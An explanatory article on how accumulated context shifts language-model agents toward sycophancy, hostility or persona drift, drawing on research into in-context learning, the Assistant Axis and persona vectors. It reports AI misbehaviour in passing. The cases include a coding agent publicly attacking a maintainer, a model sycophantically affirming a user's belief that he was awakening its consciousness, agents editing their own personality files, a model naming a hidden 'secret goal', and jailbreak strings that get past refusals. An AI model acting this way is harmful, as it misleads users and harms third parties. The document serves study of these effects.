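# How the Context Window Makes Language Model Agents Sycophantic or Hostile

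## The context window, the assistant persona and the behaviours in question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do *agents*, programs that let a model take actions such as running commands, searching the web and sending messages. A model's behaviour depends partly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. It also depends on the *context window*, which is all the text the model can take into account when it produces its next words. The weights stay the same while people use the model, so most of the difference between one conversation and another comes from the context. The same model can correct a user's mistake in one chat and applaud it in the next, or answer one person politely and insult another.

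### How a model produces text

Models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred of these steps. The model's first sentence is already part of its context when it produces the second.

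Apart from that text, almost nothing carries over from one reply to the next. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in its tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* that every turn of a conversation re-sends the whole window. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude normally re-send it themselves. Anthropic also lets them make up earlier "assistant" turns, so a history can contain replies that Claude never produced. The windows of current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

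### Pretraining, post-training and the assistant persona

Developers train a model in two main phases. In the first, *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of books, articles, code and web forums, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Predicting human writing well requires some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows.

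This phase produces a *base model*, which can continue a sermon or a forum quarrel in the right voice. Such a voice is called a *persona*, meaning the character whose manner and values a model's output expresses at a given moment. A base model can produce many personas and has no particular tendency to produce polite ones.

Developers can make a base model act roughly like an assistant just by adding text to its context. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made another helpful answer the most likely continuation. This is *in-context learning*, in which examples or other text in the context change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

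*Post-training* does change the weights. The developer runs the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforces helpful and accurate replies, and discourages harmful ones. This produces the *assistant persona*, the default helpful character that a developer trains a model to express. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training refines one of the many characters that pretraining supplied and leaves the others available, though they are unsure how complete this account is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion from measurements inside three openly available models of 27 to 70 billion weights. They found that post-training steers a model towards the assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there. If that is right, context matters so much because text in the window can bring out a character that the developer never meant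 users to meet.

### What an agent's context contains

The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent that people use through ordinary messaging apps, describes the agent's context in some detail. The table is based on OpenClaw's *Context* and *Memory overview*. The first three parts come at the start of the context, and the last three alternate as the session goes on.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | After compaction | In a new session |
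|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | OpenClaw's developers; software fills in tools, time and settings | Stays | Returns |
| Personality file | The user, the agent or both | Stays | Returns, with any edits |
| Stored memory | Mostly the agent; the user can edit it | Stays | Returns, with any additions |
| User messages | The user, and other people in a group chat | Recent ones stay; a summary replaces the rest | Gone, unless the agent saved a note |
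| The model's own replies | The model | As for user messages | As for user messages |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the web page, file or program output | A summary at most, for older ones | Gone, unless the agent saved a note |

The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that the developer or operator places at the start of the context, usually where the user can't see it. OpenClaw's software assembles a new one for each run. It includes some safety guidance, which OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes as advisory, meaning that it guides the model but does not enforce anything.

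A *personality file* is a text file that describes an agent's character and loads into its context each session. OpenClaw's is called SOUL.md, and it is short. In a sample printout from the documentation the system prompt, personality file included, runs to 38,412 characters, of which SOUL.md accounts for 912. The starting text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains the lines "Have opinions" and "Not a sycophant", and it ends by inviting the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. The agent should tell the user about any change, but this too is an instruction and nothing enforces it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers users a ready-made request to paste in, which has the agent rewrite its own file to hold strong opinions, drop anything that sounds corporate and swear where it fits. (The same request asks for "charm over cruelty".)

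Stored memory is also plain text on disk. One file holds the user's preferences and another holds lasting facts and decisions; both load when a session starts. The agent also keeps daily notes, which enter the context as tool results when it searches them. *Accumulated context* means everything added after the session starts: user messages, the model's own replies, tool results and retrieved memories. Memory loaded at the start falls outside this definition but is similar, since it came from earlier conversations.

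Long sessions eventually fill the window. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary so that the session can continue. In Anthropic's description, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise the conversation, and then sends the model the held message with the summary in place of the history. OpenClaw keeps the most recent messages word for word. Before compacting, it also runs a turn, hidden from the user, that reminds the agent to save anything important to memory.

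Compaction tends to preserve what is stored in a file. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reloads most of its startup material after compaction, including the project's main instruction file, but Anthropic warns that rules tied to particular folders are summarised along with everything else. A request, insult or apology that the user typed in the twelfth message survives only if the summary mentions it.

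### Sycophancy, hostility, discrimination and drift

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering someone more than the facts or the person's interests warrant. Suppose a user plans to put her savings into a friend's café, and her own figures show a loss every month. A model that calls the plan inspired is being sycophantic. The same praise would be correct if the figures were good, so nobody can identify sycophancy from the wording alone. Anthropic treats sycophancy as a form of dishonesty. It had another model check about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and agreeing too readily.

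*Hostility* is insulting, threatening or demeaning language aimed at the user or a third party. A model is hostile to the user if, when asked for the third time how to reset a password, it answers that a child would have managed it by now. If a user wants help with a letter to his landlord and the model's draft calls the landlord a parasite, the hostility is towards a third party, and the user may be delighted. The two kinds need separate measurement, because a test that covers only how a model treats its user would not detect the hostility in the letter.

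A model can disagree bluntly without being hostile. If it tells the woman with the café plan that the café will lose money from the first month and that she should keep her savings, it is criticising the plan, and the figures support the criticism. The reply would become hostile if the model added that only a fool would have considered the plan. Sarcasm falls between blunt disagreement and hostility, and reasonable judges will classify it differently.

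*Discriminatory output* is language or decisions that demean or disadvantage people because of the group they belong to. It need not sound unpleasant. An agent that ranks rental applicants with foreign surnames below others with the same income and references is discriminating, even if its rejection letters are polite. A slur is both discriminatory and hostile.

*Persona drift* is a departure from the assistant persona, whether sudden or gradual, that is associated with the accumulated context. Lu and colleagues use the term for slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is out of character for the model. For example, a user might spend an evening asking a cooking assistant about its inner life, and by midnight the assistant is replying as an ancient spirit and advising him to give up sleep. If an operator had written "you are an ancient spirit" in the system prompt, playing the spirit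 would not be drift, because the operator assigned that persona.

### The same-weights test

When a model starts behaving badly, people tend to say that "the AI changed", which could mean several things. We can attribute a change to context if the same weights behave differently when only the context differs.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a comparison of two probabilities. Let *x* be a question, *y* an answer and *c* the accumulated context. The first probability is *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅), the probability of the answer with no accumulated context, and the second is *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), its probability after *c*. Because replies are partly random, one odd answer is weak evidence, and an experimenter has to ask the question many times under each condition.

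In their own experiment, they asked a model questions, had it debate or read, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Answers also shifted after reading, even without an opponent trying to persuade the model. Grok 4's answers on political questions shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read texts from the opposing side. Models from different companies often disagree on the debate questions, so more firmly settled views would probably move less.

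The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 matters when interpreting the test because training determines how easily context changes a model's answers. Even when context caused a change, the weights may still be partly responsible. The change is also not necessarily for the worse, since context can lead a model to give up a bad argument for a better one.

Programmers can hold a model's weights constant fairly easily. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given model ID never change and that updates ship under a new ID. The surrounding software, such as safety filters and the code that picks tokens, can still change and cause minor differences, so a careful experimenter runs both conditions at about the same time.

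Three invented cases show what the test can settle.

A company retrains its model and releases the new version, which praises every business plan it receives. Engineers give the old and new versions exactly the same context, and only the new one gushes. The weights made the difference, so this is not a context effect. (The GPT-4o episode of 2025, in which OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users, started with a change of this sort.)

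A shop's customer-service bot becomes rude overnight. The model ID is the same as yesterday's, but a manager has added "don't put up with time-wasters" to the system prompt. The rudeness stops when engineers remove the line and returns when they put it back, so the context caused it. xAI likewise blamed added instructions for its chatbot Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

The cause is harder to identify in a long chat. Suppose a student discusses his theory of gravity with a model for two hundred messages, and the model ends up calling it a breakthrough. He then pastes the theory into a new chat and gets a list of errors. The context may explain the difference, but he needs to check that both chats used the same model and that the new one did not load stored memories of the old one. If both are true, something in the two hundred messages was responsible, possibly his own enthusiasm,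 the model's earlier compliments or the length of the exchange. An experimenter can separate these by editing the history to replace the compliments with neutral replies that the model never wrote, or by substituting an equally long conversation about something else.

### Why agents raise the stakes

A bad reply in a chat window usually reaches one person, who can close the window. An agent such as OpenClaw can read and write messages on WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and other services, so a hostile message can reach people who never chose to talk to a model and cannot see the context that produced the message. In February 2026, a coding agent published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

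Memory makes the effects last. Suppose an agent has a tense exchange with a code reviewer named Priya and writes in its notes that she is obstructive. When a new session begins a week later, the exchange is no longer in the context window, but the agent loads the note as established fact, and its first message to Priya is already curt. OpenClaw has a scheduled background process called dreaming that scores such notes and moves the ones that qualify into long-term memory. The process excludes material from untrusted sources, which should prevent a stranger from turning the agent against someone. However, notes the agent wrote itself are eligible, including the one about Priya.

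An agent that can edit its personality file can change the description of its own character. If it adds "never back down when people push" after a quarrel, that line will load in every later session, whoever the agent is dealing with. The result could look to outsiders like retraining, although the weights haven't changed. The user can undo the edit by deleting the line, provided that the agent mentioned it or the user thought to check the file.

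## Context as evidence about which character to play

Models learn in pretraining to work out who is speaking. According to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, this skill is why context can change their persona. On this account, the model behaves as if everything in the window were evidence about which character is speaking, and it produces the words that character would probably say next. ("Bayesian" refers to Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.) The account describes only behaviour, so it could be true of a system that contains nothing resembling a character.

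### From shared topics to shared characters

The idea began as an explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the 2020 model GPT-3 would continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn from examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) traced this ability to the coherence of the documents that models train on. A Wikipedia biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a model can predict the text better if it infers early that it is continuing a biography. They call what a document's sentences have in common its *latent concept*, latent because the text never states it. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and a model that infers it can complete the last example.

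Xie and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified setting, where a random process generates each document and the concept sets the probability of each step. As the number of examples grows, the probability of every wrong concept relative to the right one approaches zero. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that the data included the right concept. Prompts also join examples in ways that real documents don't (no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"), so the examples must distinguish the concepts by more than this odd format obscures them. Small networks trained on artificial documents of this kind, which are far more orderly than web text, learned from examples, and this ability depended on the documents having latent concepts.

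A character can be a latent concept, just as a biography's format can. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue this without mathematics in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as continuing whatever part the opening text gives it. The opening text's description of the part is always short, and the conversation extends or overwrites it, so a user can lead the chatbot into a different part without meaning to. The available parts come from the novels, screenplays and interviews in the training data. For example, love triangles are common in fiction, so the right sort of conversation will produce a rejected lover.

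Shanahan and colleagues also warn against picturing an actor who has studied one role. They think many characters fit the start of a conversation, and each exchange makes some of them less likely. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object but hasn't picked one. Each answer only has to be consistent with the answers before it. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, a different object may appear that fits the answers equally well.

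Their paper is mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues cite it as one of the precursors to their own account, in which post-training makes the assistant by far the most likely character before the user types anything.

### The formula

Suppose there are only two possibilities. One is a persona *c*, say a contemptuous critic. The other, *c*′, covers everything else, which in practice mostly means the assistant. Let *x* be the text in the context window. (Geng and colleagues used the same letters for different things.) Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the critic is speaking:

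*p*(*c* | *x*) = σ( log [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c*′)] + log [*p*(*x* | *c*) / *p*(*x* | *c*′)] )

The first logarithm is the *log prior odds*, which measures how likely the critic was, compared with everything else, before any of the text in *x*. The second is the *log likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more likely the critic is than the alternative to produce that text. If both would produce a line equally often, as with "Good morning", the ratio is one and its logarithm is zero, so the line doesn't change the total. A sneer adds to the total because critics sneer more often, and a patient correction subtracts from it. The *sigmoid* function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%.

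Because the terms are added together, the order of the evidence makes no difference in this simple version, though it may in real models. The line between prior and evidence can also be drawn wherever is convenient. A personality file can be treated as evidence, like any other text, or as part of the starting odds for the session that follows. If an agent's file contains instructions to swear and hold strong opinions, the agent should start closer to the critic than one with a blank file, and it should take less provocation to start playing the critic.

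The model's own replies are also evidence about which character to play. If its second reply gushes over a business plan, that suggests the character is a flatterer, and the third reply becomes more likely to gush too. A frank reply would be evidence against that.

### Why a steady build-up looks like a sudden change

In this example with invented numbers, the critic starts with a probability of 0.1%, which means odds of 1 to 999 and log odds of about −6.9. Each example of the critic's replies in the context adds 0.5 to the log odds. After 14 examples, the log odds are just above zero and the critic is slightly more likely than not. The last column of the table shows a slower build-up.

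| Examples so far | Probability of the critic, if each example adds 0.5 | Probability of the critic, with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 13% | 1.2% |
| 14 | 52% | 2.3% |
| 18 | 89% | 4.2% |
| 43 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 98% |

In the middle column, every example adds 0.5 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. Yet the eight examples after the tenth account for 76 percentage points of the change. At the start, one example raises the probability of the critic from 0.1% to less than 0.2%, which nobody would notice. At even odds, it raises the probability from 50% to 62%. A user who saw only the replies might well think the model had changed suddenly. This matters when investigating an incident, because the message just before the outburst may have contributed no more than the first message did.

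Real models respond to additional examples more slowly than the middle column suggests. Several groups have measured a model's surprise at each new example, which is higher when the model gave the example a lower probability. Surprise falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The part that context can remove is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α for the *n*th example, so its total over *N* examples is roughly proportional to *N*^(1−α). The total would grow linearly if α were zero, but with α at 0.3 it grows as *N*^0.7, so ten times as many examples supply only about five times as much evidence. The critic then reaches 50% at about 43 examples instead of 14.

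The exponent comes from measurements rather than from Bayes' theorem. An ideal reasoner would give independent examples equal weight. The discount plausibly arises because examples overlap, so a twentieth callous remark adds little to the first nineteen, but this is a guess.

The formula can also describe how post-training affects unwanted personas. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a related curve to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and one that had been through instruction training. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples in the context the behaviour still came to dominate. In the invented case, suppose training cuts the critic's starting probability tenfold, to 0.01%. With α at 0.3, the crossing moves from about 43 examples to about 64. If the account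 is right, this kind of training delays the change of persona but doesn't prevent it.

### How well the formula fits real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula directly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (posted November 2025, revised March 2026). They used a thousand yes/no questions for each of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer was "no" for half of the statements, so a model could not match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

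The researchers put up to 128 questions with the persona's answers in the context, formatted as earlier turns of a chat. They then gave the model a new question and recorded the probability it gave to the persona's answer. At each of 25 context lengths, they averaged the results over 100 random selections of questions. They also used *steering*, which pushes the model's internal activity towards or away from the persona by set amounts. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, as if the persona had started out more or less likely.

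The averaged results for Llama-3.1-8B followed the predicted S-shaped curve. The correlation between the formula's predictions and held-out measurements was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, had overall correlations of 0.98 and 0.97. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already tended towards, such as an interest in science.

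The researchers fitted the formula's four adjustable numbers separately for each persona and model, leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting the measurements there. The correlation of 0.98 therefore shows how well the formula fills in missing measurements for a persona and model it has already been fitted to. They did not use it to predict results for a new persona or a new model. The measurements also stayed near 100% for long stretches once the model had adopted a persona, which makes it easier for any S-shaped curve to fit well.

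Averages can also hide abrupt changes in individual contexts. An earlier paper with the same first author, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), raised the possibility that a model settles on one hypothesis at a time and jumps between hypotheses instead of blending them in proportion. If a hundred contexts each produced an abrupt jump at a slightly different point, their average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data, so it is a poor guide to when the model's behavior will change in a particular conversation.

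Open conversation is harder still, because a real chat mixes jokes, code, complaints and thanks, whereas every example in the experiment pointed the same way and had the same format. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. In one story, happiness dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped further down. The researchers still favour a Bayesian reading, but they say that the amount of evidence varies enormously between passages, which makes the simple curve difficult to apply. The study also tested the model's judgements about stories, not its own persona.

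The persona experiment also did not measure sycophancy or hostility. We would need further evidence to show that a model that answers "yes" to a ruthless statement will go on to insult someone.

The researchers also tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The formula fitted it just as well (0.98), and the model took on the personas after only a few examples, sooner than the smaller models did. This result does not support the idea that larger models resist context better. But all four models date from 2024, and the companies behind current commercial agents have done a great deal of post-training since then. The starting odds and the weight of each example could both be very different in their models, even if the curve has the same shape.

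### Could it just be copying?

These measurements could also be explained without characters. Models are very good at continuing patterns, so the model may be picking up a rule such as "agree with callous statements and disagree with kind ones" and applying it more reliably as the examples accumulate, without playing a psychopath.

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from Bigelow and colleagues themselves. They asked the model to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The labels in the examples were swapped, so the model had to learn the wrong names, a task that doesn't involve personality. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, but the same formula fitted the results with a correlation of 0.96, so an S-shaped curve isn't evidence that the model is playing a character.

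It may not be a sign of Bayesian inference either. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with three non-Bayesian ones on seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On toy models, when the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had the lowest error, at 0.049 against 0.062 for the runner-up. They conclude that real models are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but say they have not proved it.

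Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. They tested for the *martingale property*, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner gives an answer a 30% chance now, then its forecast after one more observation, averaged over the observations it predicts, must still be 30%. If the average were different, the learner should already be giving that forecast. In three experiments, they found models that violated this property and models whose uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

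That result counts against the strict theory. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that matters for persona change, which is that text typical of a character makes the model more likely to continue as that character. A model could weigh the evidence badly and still shift toward the character it favors. But if so, the formula is only a convenient description, and we shouldn't expect its numbers to carry over from one setting to another.

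A similar reply applies to the swapped labels. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, a latent concept can be anything that examples have in common, including a labelling rule, so the theory predicts the same kind of curve for rules and for characters. This reply is fair, but it means that we cannot use the curve to distinguish rules from characters.

Behaviour that fits a character is better evidence that the model is playing one when the model could not have copied that behaviour from the context. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. The context had not mentioned paperclips, but making them is the stock goal of the rogue AI in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this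 goal. The model seems to have filled in the rest of a familiar character from a single hint. However, AIs, secret goals and paperclips appear together so often that the completion could also be word association, and one example is not enough to settle which explanation is right.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a growing list of statements by one of three personas and estimated from the model's internal activity how much weight it gave each persona. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third, the chance level, to 0.95 after 128 statements. The model's internal activity therefore tracks which persona the text fits, but the researchers have yet to test whether changing that activity changes what the model says.

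The same paper suggests that a model can use both inference and copying. Yan and colleagues trained small networks on rolls of biased dice, with a few dice appearing in most of the training data. For those dice, the network behaved as though it recognised which die was being rolled. For dice it had never met, it relied on the frequencies in the rolls so far, which is closer to the sceptic's account. The two abilities used nearly separate parts of the network's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed the part for familiar dice, the network lost all the benefit of context on those dice and only 12% of it on new ones. Suppressing the other part removed 96% of the benefit on new dice and 4% on familiar ones. A large language model may likewise use different means to recognise a stock villain and to pick up an arbitrary labelling rule, while producing similar curves for both.

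Other cases fit no character. Automated searches have found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and it is hard to see which character such a string would be evidence for. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the underlying model that disrupt its portrayal of the assistant. They may be right, but the account becomes difficult to refute if any behaviour that suits no character can be attributed to a fault.

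The disagreement matters in practice. Suppose an agent's history is full of curt replies to one code reviewer. If the agent is only copying, it should be curt in similar exchanges and normal elsewhere. If it is in effect playing someone who despises his colleagues, it should also show contempt in situations unlike any in its history, such as when it writes to a new contributor or summarises someone else's work. Bigelow and colleagues drew their examples and test questions from the same set, so their results fit either explanation. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to fill the context with one kind of bad behaviour and test for another.

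## How personas appear in a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity, like its replies, can give evidence about its persona. Anyone with access to a model's weights can record the numbers it calculates while it reads a prompt and writes a reply, and can change those numbers to see whether the reply changes. Researchers have used these methods to measure how far a conversation moves a model from the assistant persona, and to look for signs of flattery or malice before the reply begins.

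### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer produces several thousand numbers for the token, called *activations*. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, so the word "fine" produces different activations in a parking notice than at the end of an argument.

Averaging a reply's activations over its tokens gives a single point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those dimensions. To find a direction for a trait, researchers usually take the average point for replies that show the trait and subtract the average point for replies that don't.

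Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (4, 1) when it replies as an assistant and (1, 5) when it replies as a pirate. Subtracting the pirate average from the assistant average gives (3, −4), the direction from pirate to assistant. To calculate a new reply's *projection*, or its position along this direction, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction, add the results, and divide by the direction's length, which is 5. The average assistant reply scores 1.6 and the average pirate reply scores −3.4. A reply at (3, 2) scores 0.2, which is between the two averages but closer to the assistant's. The projection ignores differences at right angles to the direction, so two very different replies can have the same score.

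A direction found this way might correlate with the trait without affecting the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. If this makes the replies more pirate-like, the direction does affect behaviour.

### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied this method to 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and hive, in the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prepared five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. Each model also answered the questions as itself, with no system prompt or a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

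Models do not always take on the role they are given, so another model, GPT-4.1 mini, classified each response as fully playing the role, showing some of its attributes while still admitting to being an AI, or ignoring the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from the full responses and, separately, from the partial ones, if there were at least ten of that kind. Each average is a *role vector*, and each model had between 377 and 463 of them.

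They then ran *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The characters differed in surprisingly few ways, with 4 to 19 components covering 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The roles' positions on the first component were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Ghosts, bards and leviathans were at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at the other. The model's default activity was only 3% of the range from the reviewers' end, but it was somewhere in the middle on the other leading components.

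The *Assistant Axis* is a direction in a model's internal activity that measures how close its current persona is to the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the average of all the complete role vectors from the average default activity. They compared it with the first component using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity at the middle layer was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend subtraction over the first component for other models, because the largest difference between characters in those models may not be how close they are to the assistant.

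Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma, when steered much further, wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever the prompt.

The researchers also added the axis to two base models. Both became more likely to describe their job as supporting people, as a therapist or consultant does, and less likely to describe a religious purpose. This fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that post-training refines a character that pretraining already supplied.

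### Why distance from the assistant is not harm

When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. "Petty" was among the five traits least like the default activity in both Gemma and Llama, and Llama's five also included "sarcastic". The end furthest from the default therefore includes characters who might insult a user, but it also includes poets and romantics, and one of the least assistant-like traits in Qwen was "goofy".

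In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a role and a harmless question, then made a harmful request, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Qwen rarely gave a harmful answer when its first reply was near the assistant end. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further away, but they also depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The angel's prompt, quoted in Anthropic's summary of the research, described "a celestial guardian embodying pure benevolence". Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona makes it possible, but not certain, that the model will take on harmful traits.

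For the same reason, the axis cannot distinguish sycophancy from hostility. A companion who adores the user and a critic who despises him could have the same projection, so when a score is low, someone still has to read the transcript to see how the model is behaving.

### Which conversations moved the models

In the main conversation experiment, the models under test had no system prompt and no instruction to play a character. Three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, played the users. The conversations covered programming help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each of these four domains, the researchers invented five users and gave each one 20 topics. Each pairing of a tested model with a model playing the users therefore produced 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The researchers then averaged the activations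 at each turn and projected them onto the axis.

The models drifted slightly in programming and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, they moved well towards the other end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

The model stayed close to the assistant when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or a tighter edit. The messages that preceded low scores included confessions of distress, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and complaints that it was still "hedging". Writing help kept the model close to the assistant on average, but requests to take on a rougher or more personal literary voice also preceded low scores.

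Therapy-like talk led models away from the assistant, which may seem odd because therapists are among the characters that the axis brought out in base models. One possible explanation is that the models stopped acting as counsellors and became more like friends. In one case study, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen eventually promised to stay with the user forever. In another, a user came to believe that he was awakening the model's consciousness and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen answered cautiously at first but later told him, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", which Lu and colleagues describe as sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs. By then, Qwen's projection had fallen, and it stayed low. The researchers designed both conversations to provoke trouble, so they show what can happen at low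 projections but not how often it does.

The averages can also reflect the subject of a conversation, because a reply to a grieving user differs from a reply about a spreadsheet in vocabulary, tone and length, whichever persona is speaking. Since the latest message strongly predicts where a reply falls on the axis, part of the apparent drift may be a change of subject. The users were also language models. People checked that the transcripts looked natural, but a simulated user instructed to discuss AI consciousness may press the point for fifteen turns when a person would have stopped sooner.

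*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) supports the link with emotion using a different method. The researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. They studied a small model, Gemma-3-4B, as itself, in four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as a storyteller. Two features were usually active in role-play and stories, and suppressing them made the model sound like an assistant describing a character instead of being one. The researchers call the state these features help produce *Immersive Simulation Mode*.

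This mode sometimes appeared when nobody had asked the model to play a character. The clearer of the two features was active in about 4% of ordinary assistant replies, but in 23% when users expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. In some of those replies, the model became theatrical and added stage directions. Gemma changed immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B changed gradually over several turns. The odd replies were dramatic rather than hostile, and none of the four assigned roles was nasty.

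Danilov and colleagues also found that part of the assistant persists when the model plays a role. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role, including the dog. Characters in stories, by contrast, mostly lacked the assistant's features. A model playing a role may therefore keep some of the assistant's habits, such as comforting people, which can easily become sycophantic.

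### Persona vectors

To distinguish sycophancy from hostility in a model's activations, researchers need a direction for each trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced such directions, called *persona vectors*, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A trait's persona vector is the model's average activations when it shows the trait minus its average activations when it shows the opposite.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. For "evil", one prompt asks for a character who manipulates and harms people, and a contrasting prompt asks for a harmless one. The model answers the same questions under both. Asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, the evil character keeps the cash and returns the wallet empty. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers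 discard answers that fail on either. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over the answers, and subtract:

*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

Here *h*⁺ stands for the activations of the evil answers, *h*⁻ for those of the harmless ones, and *v* for the persona vector at one layer. For sycophancy, the positive prompt asks the model to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. In their own experiments, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per persona before filtering.

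They applied the method to saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from these early copies could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest were only roughly aligned with the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3). Later training on sample dialogues suppressed impoliteness, but evil and sycophancy fell only when the developers trained the model on preferences between replies.

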